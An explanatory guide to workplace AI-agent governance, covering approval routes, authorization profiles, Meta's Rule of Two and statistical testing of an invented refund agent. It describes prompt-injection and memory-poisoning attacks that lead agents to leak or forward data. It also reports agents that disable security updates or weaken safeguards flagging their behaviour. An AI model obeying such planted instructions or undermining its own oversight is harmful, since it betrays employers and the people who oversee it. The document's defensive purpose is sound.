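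The agency also says staff often turn to unapproved tools because existing policies are unclear or too restrictive, or because the approved tools don't meet their needs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. It gave similar advice about shadow IT before agents became common. Simon B (2023), one of its researchers, wrote that technical controls were only part of the solution and that staff should be able to say when a policy stops them from working effectively.

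This advice is the agency's reasoned judgment, which it hasn't tested by comparing open employers with strict ones. The main figure it cites, Microsoft's 71%, only suggests that unapproved use is common. But an employer can act on the tools it knows about, and staff are more likely to list them honestly if they don't expect punishment. Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, suggests asking staff "what are you using, and what does it save you" and treating the answers as a specification for the approved tool.

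The argument for strict enforcement is strongest where the data is regulated or secret. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that agents need almost full access to a user's browser, computer and cloud files, which may include student and health records protected by US law. It says campus IT departments may block agents for this reason. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system handling health information may need a special contract with the vendor. If an employee's agent sends a patient's record to a vendor without that contract, the disclosure may be unlawful even if nobody misuses the record, and talking to the employee afterwards won't undo it.

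Strictness is also more practical here. A hospital can't block every AI tool on the internet, but it can block agents from its own patient record system, check that system's logs, and discipline people who deliberately get around the block. A manufacturer can do the same for its unreleased designs. The hospital can still listen to a doctor who says the block wastes an hour a day, and it can promise not to punish a nurse who reports a mistake.

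### When an employee's experiment needs review

Many agents start as something an employee built to save time. The World Economic Forum recommends bringing such an agent under formal governance as soon as it interacts with the organization's systems, operates across teams or takes consequential actions.

Suppose an analyst builds an agent that tidies spreadsheets of public data on a laptop. In the third week she connects it to the finance department's shared drive, which meets the first condition. In the fifth week two colleagues in sales copy it, and by the eighth it is emailing price quotes to customers. If nobody reviews it until a customer complains about a wrong quote, the company has to investigate three slightly different versions, and the analyst may have left by then.

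The shared drive is the best place to catch this agent because IT can require approval before anything new connects to it. IT may never notice a colleague copying a file of instructions, so the policy has to require anyone who shares an agent to report it. The builder also has to recognize consequential actions, which is easier if the policy gives examples such as sending a quote or changing a customer's record.

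The condition about the organization's systems, read literally, covers an agent that only reads its owner's work calendar. If such an agent needs the same review as one that pays invoices, people will stop reporting small experiments. The World Economic Forum's authorization record for an agent has seven sections, but the Forum lets organizations match the amount of detail to the risk. A calendar reader might need only a page that names its owner, its access and what it must not do. The Forum also wants organizations to write down the expected benefit before deployment, so that they can judge whether the agent is worth the work of governing it.

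### The request route

Staff need a way to ask for an agent that isn't on the list. At Convictional, they email the chief executive, which is quick in a small company but wouldn't work in one with 20,000 employees. At Minnesota, a team that assesses vendors reviews every case in which a vendor gets access to university data. It repeats the review when the use changes significantly or the product changes, including for a new model version. This is thorough, but the same reviewers have to handle both new requests and each update to a popular agent.

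Kansas asks for IT review of custom agents but sets no deadline for the review. An employee with a report due on Friday can't tell whether the review will finish in time. If she uses the agent anyway, she has a reason not to submit the request, since it would reveal what she has done. Her colleagues learn that the rule only slows down the people who follow it.

Review teams can fall behind quickly. If 12 requests arrive each week and the team can complete eight, 40 are waiting after ten weeks, and a new request waits five weeks for review. If half of the requests are for sandbox trials or read-only access to harmless data, and the help desk can approve those from a checklist, the review team gets only six a week and the queue shrinks.

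A large employer could set these targets and adjust them once it knows how many requests it gets:

| Request | Who reviews it | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in a sandbox with invented data | IT help desk, from a checklist | One working day |
| Limited use on one employee's own files or mail | IT security and the employee's manager | Five working days |
| Sensitive data, several teams or consequential actions | Security, legal and risk staff, with the business owner | A date agreed within five working days |

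A request to use an agent should fit on one page and name the agent and its add-ons, the job it would do, the accounts and data it would use, the actions it would take and the person who would be responsible for it. If the reviewers refuse, they should give a reason and suggest an approved tool that does a similar job.

The policy also needs a rule for missed review deadlines. Convictional lets staff experiment with a tool if approval takes longer than 24 hours. This gives the reviewer a good reason to decide promptly, but Convictional doesn't define "experiment". Its prohibitions presumably still apply, yet an employee could reasonably think they may try the agent on real company files. A safer rule would give the employee a sandbox after the deadline and send the overdue request to the reviewer's manager.

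### A clause for a mail-reading agent

Here is an invented clause for an inbox agent that the employer provides:

> You may use the company's inbox agent on your own work mailbox, through a separate account that IT will give it. The agent may read messages from the last 30 days, label them and save draft replies. It may archive a message or accept a meeting only after you approve that action. It may not send, forward or delete mail, open links, or use add-ons that IT has not listed. You may not use it on shared mailboxes or on any mailbox in the legal or HR department, and you may not connect any other agent to work mail from any device, including your own. You are responsible for the replies you send and the actions you approve, and the head of customer service is responsible for the agent's permissions. IT records which messages the agent opens and what it does, and keeps the record for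 90 days. If the agent does something unexpected, you must stop it and tell the security desk that day. We will not discipline you for an honest mistake that you report.

A vague version might read, "Employees may use AI agents for email responsibly, with appropriate oversight, and must protect sensitive information." Suppose a saleswoman lets an agent answer routine questions and reads its sent messages every evening. At 10 a.m. it promises a customer a 20% discount, and she finds out at 6 p.m. She thinks a daily check was appropriate oversight, while her manager thinks she should have read each reply before it went out. Both interpretations fit the vague version, whereas the detailed version would have required her to send the reply herself.

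The IT department also can't enforce the vague clause, because "responsibly" doesn't correspond to any setting in a mail system. It can enforce "may not forward" by withholding the agent's permission to forward mail. Then, if a hostile email tells the agent to forward a contract and the agent tries to obey, the attempt will fail. IT has to check how the mail system groups permissions, since some systems let any program that can write drafts also send them.

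Even the detailed clause leaves some risk. The saleswoman may send drafts without reading them, and a hostile email could still make the agent label an urgent message as junk. The employer needs evidence of how often the agent makes such errors before offering it to staff on these terms.

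## Setting the criteria an agent must meet

Before an employer sets criteria for an agent, it should check that the job needs one. The World Economic Forum's test is whether the employer can define success without specifying every step. An agent is useful when the software has to choose its tools, revisit an earlier decision or act on new information. Even a complex procedure with a hundred steps is a job for ordinary automation if those steps are fixed.

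An online shop might automate its plain returns with a simple program and consider an agent only for messier complaints. If the shop refunds any unopened item that comes back within 30 days, a program can check the date and the warehouse record and then pay. It gives the same answer every time, whatever the customer says. An agent makes more sense when, for example, a lamp arrived cracked, its replacement was the wrong colour, and the customer now wants to keep it for half the price. The shop can describe a fair outcome for such a complaint but can't list the steps in advance.

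The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also want organizations to consider cutting back or dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. For example, a shop that requires staff to approve every refund for a $3 item could stop requiring approval.

The two tests partly conflict. The agencies see agents as suited to "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks", but the Forum would often leave well-defined tasks to ordinary automation. An employer that applies both tests is left with a fairly narrow group of jobs, in which the steps vary from case to case and mistakes do little harm.

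### What six cyber agencies recommend

The agencies' joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, dates from May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two American agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They sort the risks of agents into five groups:

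- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires.
- Design and configuration risks come from a careless setup. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent has its permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling add-on can keep using those permissions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks come from an agent pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent that has to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
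- Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools. One agent invents a figure, and the next treats it as a fact.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which of them caused the error.

Excess permissions make a small break-in much worse. In the agencies' procurement example, an attacker takes over a minor tool and gains the procurement agent's broad access. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents had come to trust its output. The attacker can now rewrite contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, while the tool by itself might have exposed a few delivery dates.

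Suppose the company had let the agent read contracts but not change them, and prepare payments but not approve them. With the same attacker and an equally susceptible agent, the break-in would have leaked contract terms and produced some bogus draft payments, which a clerk could reject. An employer should therefore ask what someone could do with an agent's permissions after taking it over, as well as how likely a takeover is.

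The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive".

An appendix to the guidance lists 18 security prerequisites, ten for design and eight for development. Most are good practice for any software, such as strong authentication, access limited to what each role needs, credentials that expire when a job is done, and a tested incident response plan. A company that can't control what its employees' accounts can reach is therefore not ready to give accounts to agents, however good the agents are.

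The agencies want organizations to use only components that the owner "fully understands". This prerequisite is impossible to meet literally because nobody fully understands a large language model. The Forum acknowledges that such a model's reasoning can be opaque even to experts. A realistic version would require the owner to understand what each component can access, what it can change and how to turn it off.

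### The Forum's authorization profile

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a written record of what an organization allows one agent to do in one workflow. It differs from the developer's documentation, which describes what the agent can do. The profile has seven sections, each with a test for when it is complete. The table shows shortened versions of the tests and an example profile for an invented refund agent.

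| Section | Complete when | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The organization has approved the agent's mission, limits, escalation triggers and owner | Settles complaints about damaged or wrong items; passes suspected fraud and legal threats to a person; the head of customer service owns it |
| B. Operating context | The owner has accepted a record of the workflow, systems, data and jurisdictions | Reads complaint emails and order records, including names and addresses but not card numbers; US customers only |
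| C. Authority and consequential events | Every action is permitted, conditional or prohibited, and each consequential one has a checkpoint and an approver | Refunds up to $50 per order by itself; a supervisor approves anything larger |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Working controls enforce every limit, and staff have tested how to pause the agent and revoke its access | The payment system rejects refunds over the limit or to a new card, and stops the agent's refunds at $2,000 a day |
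| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The agent has met the thresholds for its level of risk in repeatable tests | Wrong refunds in no more than 1% of cases; no forbidden payment goes through |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Alerts, logs and the incident process work, and the log records the version in use | Logs each message read and each payment; alerts the duty manager when refunds reach $1,800 in a day |
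| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | The required people have approved the release and set dates and triggers for review | Signed by the head of customer service, the finance director as risk owner and the head of security; review in three months |

The agent has to pass two gates before it goes live. At the design gate, the deployment owner and the risk owner approve sections A to E as a plan. By then the shop has set the limit at $50 and decided that wrong refunds must stay below 1%, but it may not have built or tested anything. At the release gate, the shop must show that the controls work in the real system, that the agent has met its thresholds, that monitoring is running and that everyone required has signed.

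Sections D and E therefore come up at both gates. The shop makes its commitments at the first gate and presents evidence on whether it met them at the second. The commitments come first because, if the shop ran the tests first and found 3% of refunds wrong, a team that had already announced a launch date would be tempted to decide that 3% was acceptable.

Two of the Forum's rules are especially useful for agents that handle money. Under the first, no critical limit should depend solely on another AI system to check it. The shop could use a second model to look for suspicious refunds, but the payment system should enforce the $50 limit. Under the second rule, when one agent calls on another, the agent it calls may do only what both have permission to do. If the shop's delivery-tracking agent, which can't make payments, asks the refund agent to make one, the refund agent must refuse. This rule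 would block one route to the confused deputy problem.

The Forum developed the profile through workshops and interviews with practitioners and calls it an early contribution to a standard. The Forum offers no data on whether organizations that use the profile have fewer incidents. The profile's clearest benefit is that blank sections are easy to see, so a team that hasn't named an approver can notice the problem before launch.

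### Sorting actions by authority and reversibility

Section C requires someone to decide which actions an agent may take alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers more help with this than the Forum or the cyber agencies do. IMDA launched it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

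IMDA separates the factors that make a failure worse from those that make it more likely. A failure does more damage if the job leaves little room for error, or if the agent handles sensitive data, can access outside systems, can change things as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. A failure is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, does complicated work, reads material from strangers, or is part of a complex system. An agent from an outside vendor also carries more risk because the organization using it can see and control less of it.

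The refund agent is a mixed case under these factors. It reads strangers' emails, sees personal data and makes payments that are hard to recover, but it has only a few possible actions. IMDA gives no weights for the factors, so two careful reviewers could place the agent in different risk classes.

Dayos, a business software company featured in the framework, used three questions to sort the requests that its own IT support agent receives. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step:

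- The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, access requests and status enquiries. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software.

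The scheme is simple enough for staff to remember, but its first group is questionable. IMDA says that every action in it is reversible and that errors therefore cause no lasting damage. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password back and still can't recover the files the impostor copied in the meantime. An employer should therefore ask whether it can undo an action's consequences, and how soon anyone would notice that it needed to.

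Here is how the shop might classify its refund agent's actions:

| Action | Can the shop undo the consequences? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order behind a complaint | Not if the agent discloses it to the wrong person | Permitted for that order only |
| Offer a replacement | Usually, until it ships | Permitted |
| Refuse a refund | Mostly, by paying later | Conditional: a person confirms |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | Rarely | Permitted, up to the daily cap |
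| Refund more than $50 | Rarely | Conditional: a supervisor approves |
| Send a refund to a different card | Rarely, and thieves would ask for it | Prohibited |

The shop can't decide every row by reversibility alone. A $20 refund is hard to recover, but the shop can afford to lose it, so the agent may pay it without asking anyone. A refusal is easier to correct, but the shop wants a person to confirm it because an angry customer may never come back. The daily cap matters as much as the limit on each refund. Someone who found a message that reliably tricked the agent could otherwise collect $50 hundreds of times, but the cap keeps the agent's refund losses to at most $2,000 a day.

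### A short rule and what it misses

An employer may want something shorter than a seven-section profile. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the best-known attempt. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
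- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule resembles the "lethal trifecta" that security researchers saw in OpenClaw, but it covers any harmful change as well as leaks. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three because it reads new messages, searches the existing inbox and sends replies.

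The refund agent also has all three. It reads customers' emails, sees their records and makes payments, so letting it pay $50 without approval breaks the rule. The shop could comply by having a person approve every refund. It could also replace free-text complaints with a form that offers only fixed choices, which would keep out an attacker's instructions. But customers couldn't use the form to explain a problem like the cracked lamp, and the shop hardly needs an agent to process fixed choices.

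The rule is easy to remember and quickly identifies agents that need a closer look. But it applies equally to a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer. A shop that has capped its losses at $2,000 a day might reasonably break the rule. A bank might want a person to approve large transfers even when the agent satisfies it.

The rule also covers only prompt injection. An agent that reads only the company's own files and can delete them has two of the properties, so it passes, but it could still misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong folder. A diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label overstates the rule, whose stated purpose is to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection.

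The rule applies to one session at a time, so it also misses risks that an agent's memory carries between sessions. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) describes an attacker who plants two harmless-looking instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The second is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. When the agent later writes a report, it follows both instructions and leaks the data. An employer that applies the rule therefore has to treat memory as untrusted if the agent has ever read a stranger's message. The rule also doesn't require an owner, a log or a way to stop the agent.

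### The agent, its permissions and the organization

The criteria in these sources concern the agent itself, its permissions, or the organization that runs it, and each type calls for different evidence.

| Subject | Examples of criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It finishes the job correctly, follows company policy, resists prompt injection and treats similar cases alike | Failure rates from repeated tests |
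| Its permissions | It has its own account and the least access it needs, and can't change its own limits, logs or off switch | Attempts to break each limit, all of which should fail |
| The organization | It has a named owner, staff who can stop the agent, a rehearsed incident plan and approvers who notice mistakes | Signed records, drills and checks on approvers |

Evidence about the agent itself is the hardest to get because agents are inconsistent even on the same task, so a test can only estimate how often one fails. A payment limit, such as $50 per refund, is much easier to check. If the agent tries to refund $51 and the payment system refuses, the limit works in that case, and testers can then try other ways around it.

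Permissions have to provide most of the safety for an immature agent. The shop doesn't know how often a clever email will fool its agent, but it can limit the agent's payouts to $2,000 a day. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions. The limits need testing because, as IMDA warns in its OpenClaw study, underlying system settings may stop a network restriction from working. IMDA also wants the off switch, logging and controls on outgoing connections to run on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

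Tight permissions can't make up for an unprepared organization. If the refund agent starts insulting customers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the payment cap won't help, and the shop needs someone awake and authorized to switch it off. The Forum wants organizations to rehearse this before launch. They should also decide in advance how to settle disagreements between the person who runs the agent and the person who answers for its risks.

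The people who approve an agent's actions need checking too. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A supervisor who approves 300 refunds in a row at four seconds each is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean a careless supervisor or a good agent. The Forum's test cases with known answers would help the shop tell which.

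### Who sets the numbers

The agencies, the Forum and IMDA mostly describe the evidence an organization should collect, and give no general figure for passing. The agencies recommend having testers look for loopholes in an agent but don't say how many failures are acceptable. The Forum requires an agent to meet "deployment thresholds" for its level of risk but lets the organization choose them. IMDA wants each organization to decide whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable.

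A universal number would make little sense, because the same error rate can be trivial in one job and ruinous in another. Suppose the refund agent handles 400 complaints a week with an average refund of $25, and the shop will accept $100 a week in wrong refunds. If a wrong refund costs the full amount on average, the highest acceptable error rate is:

$100 ÷ (400 × $25) = 1%

If a furniture shop with the same tolerance used the agent for 400 refunds a week, averaging $1,000 each, the threshold would be 0.025%, or about one wrong refund every ten weeks. The same agent could therefore qualify in one shop but not the other.

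In the Forum's scheme, the business team adopting the agent sets the thresholds with the agent's developers and people who know the work. The risk owner then has to approve them at the design gate. This division makes sense because the customer service manager knows what a wrong refund costs, which the vendor doesn't, and the finance director has less reason than either to choose thresholds the agent is sure to meet. IMDA also advises setting pass/fail criteria before deployment.

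The team should set a separate threshold for each kind of failure. A 1% limit on wrong refunds is a business decision, like an allowance for shoplifting losses. The limit on payments to a new card should be zero, because the shop's software is supposed to block them, and if even one goes through in testing, the control is broken.

Even a well-chosen threshold is unreliable if the test behind it is unreliable. The agencies warn that many current agent evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and capture real conditions only partly. They conclude that these weaknesses make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. An employer should therefore set limits on spending and access that assume the agent will sometimes perform worse in use than in testing.

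Standards bodies may eventually provide better tests. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. According to Captain Compliance, NIST set a deadline of 9 March for information on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorization.

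At its launch, the initiative offered consultations and plans but no criteria that a shop could apply to a refund agent. The law firm Pillsbury says the work includes methods for assessing agents' performance, resilience and security. The firm thinks the results could later influence what companies demand from vendors and what regulators expect of companies. A shared test would let a buyer compare two agents, but the buyer would still have to decide how many errors it could tolerate.

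### Does the low-risk limit still make sense?

Some companies already give agents work that the agencies' advice would seem to rule out. IMDA's framework describes Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent helps calculate salaries, checks expense claims and arranges payments, which by most standards is sensitive work and not low-risk.

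Another company in the framework, Stability Solutions, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its functions, including software engineering and marketing. It gives them access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August, also assumes that agents are "taking on increasingly complex roles". OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in companies using them for more than trivial jobs.

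These examples show that firms are going beyond the agencies' limit, but they are weak evidence that doing so is safe. The accounts of Terminal 3 and Stability Solutions give no error rates. Both companies also sell technology for protecting or verifying data and benefit from looking like careful users of agents. Companies whose agents lost money are less likely to volunteer for a government's collection of good examples.

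Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a job's risk before or after the employer adds controls. Payroll, for example, is a high-risk job without them. Terminal 3's payroll agent works with reference numbers while secure hardware handles the private data, so the agent never sees salaries or bank details. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the total payment, and the hardware blocks anything outside the approved limits. If these controls work as described, a confused or hijacked agent could do much less damage than it could without them.

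The agencies aren't entirely consistent either. They limit agents to low-risk tasks, yet recommend that several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if agents never took part in such actions. They may expect some organizations to ignore the limit and want them to be safer when they do. Their caution is still reasonable because controls can fail too, as in their example of the support agent's out-of-date permissions.

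The low-risk limit is a sensible default for an immature agent. An exception is reasonable if the employer tries to break the agent's limits and can show from the results that the employer could survive the worst outcome. Terminal 3's design might qualify. Stability Solutions' internal agents would be harder to justify as an exception, because they can read almost everything and could therefore leak it. The company recognizes some of this danger. When it built an agent to talk to outsiders, it restricted the agent's data and had employees vet messages before the agent saw them.

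A strict reading of the limit also has a drawback that the agencies don't consider. Almost every work mailbox contains something sensitive, so "non-sensitive tasks only" would rule out the inbox agents that many employees want most. Some of them would probably connect one anyway, without approval or controls, so an employer that applies the limit strictly to mail needs another way to save those employees time.

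### When the checklist becomes the problem

Long reviews can also push people towards unapproved agents. The joint guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices in addition to the 18 prerequisites. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 20 hours to check them all for one agent. Many are for developers and vendors, so an employer buying a finished product can ask the vendor for evidence on those. But an employee who wants an agent to tidy a spreadsheet of public data still won't wait for such a review, and will learn to avoid the next one by describing the agent as something else.

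This objection is plausible and fits the research on the limited effort employees will put into security, but there is little direct evidence about agents. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how independently they act and what they can access. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest may need a review of their technical design and testing. Singapore's government technology agency simplified its rules for connecting coding agents to outside tools because the original setup was too cumbersome. IMDA's accounts of the two organizations don't show whether fewer people bypassed the rules as a result.

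Most of the criteria matter only for agents with a lot of authority, so an employer can shorten the review without lowering its standards. It could start with these questions:

- Does the agent have all three of the properties in Meta's rule?
- Can it spend money, delete anything or contact people outside the company?
- Would a mistake be hard to notice or undo?

If all the answers are no, a one-page profile should be enough. The spreadsheet agent would pass in a few minutes. The refund agent would need all seven sections, which is reasonable because it can issue $2,000 in refunds a day.

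A light route gives people a reason to understate what their agent can do. An employee may also answer honestly and later connect the agent to the customer database. The employer can prevent much of this by giving every agent on the light route an account that can't spend money, delete data, send messages outside the company or open sensitive files. Anyone whose agent needs more access then has to ask for it, and IT can decide whether the agent needs a full review.

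## Testing an agent against the criteria

Once an agent's owner and risk owner have agreed on its thresholds, someone has to test whether the agent meets them. The invented online shop requires its refund agent to get no more than 1% of refunds wrong and never make a forbidden payment. The shop can collect real complaints, define what counts as a failure, and run the agent repeatedly in a sandbox, adding hostile messages and broken tools. It can also rehearse stopping the agent and record which version it tested.

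### Choosing cases and defining failure

The test cases should come from the job the agent will do. The shop could draw 1,200 complaints at random from the past year and replace the customers' names and addresses. It might use 400 of them to improve the agent's instructions and hold back 800 for the final test. If the team rewrites the instructions until the agent passes the first 400, those results show little about how it will handle new complaints. A random sample will contain few rare but expensive cases, such as fraud, so the shop should collect extra ones and report those results separately.

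Someone then has to decide the right outcome for each complaint, and this is easy to get wrong. τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer service requests, had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, the agents' accuracy improved significantly. Two of the shop's staff should judge each complaint separately and compare answers. If they can't agree, the shop's refund policy is unclear, and the shop should fix it before counting the agent's answer as wrong.

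The definition of failure should cover the agent's actions as well as the result. An agent that refunds the correct $30 after opening another customer's order has still broken a rule. Rabanser and colleagues therefore checked full records of the τ-bench conversations for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, so the shop has good reason to check amounts with ordinary software.

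The shop would also do better to keep a separate count of complaints that the agent passes to a person, and to set a limit on them, such as 20% of all complaints. If they all counted as successes, an agent could pass the test by handing over everything. Counting them all as failures would lead the shop to favour agents that guess.

### Average success and consistency

A single run of each complaint gives an average success rate, but it can't show whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow. To measure that, the shop has to run the same complaints several times. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency like this:

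consistency = average over all cases of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent gets a case right. A case scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table compares two invented agents that each handle 100 complaints five times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Right every time on 80 complaints, wrong every time on 20 | Right four times out of five on every complaint |
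| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Complaints right at least once | 80% | 100% |
| Complaints right all five times | 80% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If the 20 complaints that agent A gets wrong have something in common, such as a missing order number, the shop can send such complaints to staff and let the agent handle the rest. Agent B could get any complaint wrong, so a person would have to check all of them. Yet agent B would look better in a demonstration where the vendor can try again after a mistake.

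Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models, even though they turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Overall reliability improved slightly, mostly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, which has more open-ended tasks such as browsing the web and handling files.

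An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but an employer has to decide about one that is sometimes wrong, and can't assume that its consistency will improve along with the model. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest, and the researchers tried only one software setup per benchmark, so the shop should measure its own agent instead of relying on the study's scores.

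The researchers also asked the agents how confident they were in each result. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success better than that of older models, but on GAIA they had become no better at telling their successes from their failures. If an agent reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 90% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check.

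Organizations can accept more inconsistency from an agent when a person checks its output before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations could require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent leaves the sandbox, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right may be useful to a shop clerk who checks its drafts, but the shop couldn't let it pay customers unsupervised.

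### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent gets a share p of complaints wrong and the runs are independent, so that one result says nothing about the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean runs, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 10% with 95% confidence. After 300 it can rule out rates above about 1%, and after 3,000 it can rule out rates above about 0.1%.

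If the agent fails during the test, the shop needs more runs to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | Runs needed to rule out rates above 1% | Runs needed to rule out rates above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Good agents often fail a short test that allows no failures. An agent that gets 0.3% of refunds wrong is well within the shop's limit, but it would fail a 300-run test of this kind about 59% of the time. It would pass a 775-run test that allows three failures about 79% of the time. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of passing either test, so the longer test is fairer to good agents without being more lenient.

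The shop has to choose the number of runs beforehand and count every attempt. If a team changes a few words in the instructions and repeats the 300-run test ten times, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of completing at least one test without a failure.

Repeating cases also makes a test look bigger than it is. If the shop runs 60 complaints five times each, it has 300 runs but only 60 different complaints. An agent that always mishandles parcels lost at customs can pass all 300 if none of the 60 involves customs. In the worst case, repeats always give the same result, and the bound on the failure rate is 3/60, or 5%. Repeats help measure consistency, but the shop needs different complaints to estimate the overall failure rate.

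Test runs alone can't establish that something almost never happens. The agent handles about 20,800 complaints a year, so the shop would need more than 62,000 runs without a failure to show that the agent would pay a forbidden card less than once a year. Testing the payment block directly, as with the $50 limit, takes much less work.

### Jobs with many steps

To settle a complaint, an agent may have to find the order, check the warehouse record, read the policy, work out an amount and so on. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a job with 20 steps that must all succeed will succeed 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. With 50 steps, this falls to about 61%. For a 20-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

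This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which they often aren't. If each of the 20 steps fails in 1% of jobs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no job has more than one failure, and 99% if all the failures occur in the same 1% of jobs, perhaps because those customers write in a language the agent handles badly.

An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, which would raise the success rate above the formula's prediction. But a success rate measured on isolated steps can be too optimistic for a long job, in which the agent works from its own earlier notes. If each of the last ten of the 20 steps succeeds only 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 67% of the time. The shop should test complaints from start to finish, and use the results for separate steps to find where the agent goes wrong.

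### Broken tools and hostile messages

Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, for example by having them time out or reject the agent's login. In other runs, they changed date formats and the names of data fields, or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. They divided the agent's accuracy under each disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when tools fail scores 0.9.

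Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some did much worse with reworded instructions. The shop should therefore write several versions of each common request, such as "cancel my order" and "I don't want this any more". The good results with failing tools are only mildly reassuring, because the researchers tested only a few of the faults an agent might encounter.

The shop also needs to test the faults that would cost it most. Suppose the payment system makes a $40 refund but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again pays the customer $80. To find this problem, the test has to let a refund go through and delay its confirmation, not just block payments altogether.

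Hostile messages need a different kind of test because attackers adapt. If the agent resists 300 prompt injections from a published list, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for similar attacks. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who reads the agent's replies, changes the message and tries again. Once the attacker finds a message that works, the agent could fail almost every time it receives it.

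The shop could give skilled testers a week to try to extract a refund, let them see how the agent responds, and record how long they take to succeed. If they succeed on the second day, the shop should work out how much money they could have taken before the payment limits stopped them. Even if they fail all week, somebody with more time may still find a way.

### Rehearsing a stop

The shop should practice stopping the agent during a busy test, without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they take to react and how much the agent does before it stops. An agent that refunds $50 every ten seconds would refund $600 during a two-minute delay.

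Staff should then check that the agent's password no longer works, that no scheduled task restarts it and that someone can finish the half-completed refunds. They also need to confirm that the agent can't change its own off switch or alerts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

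### Results belong to one version and one job

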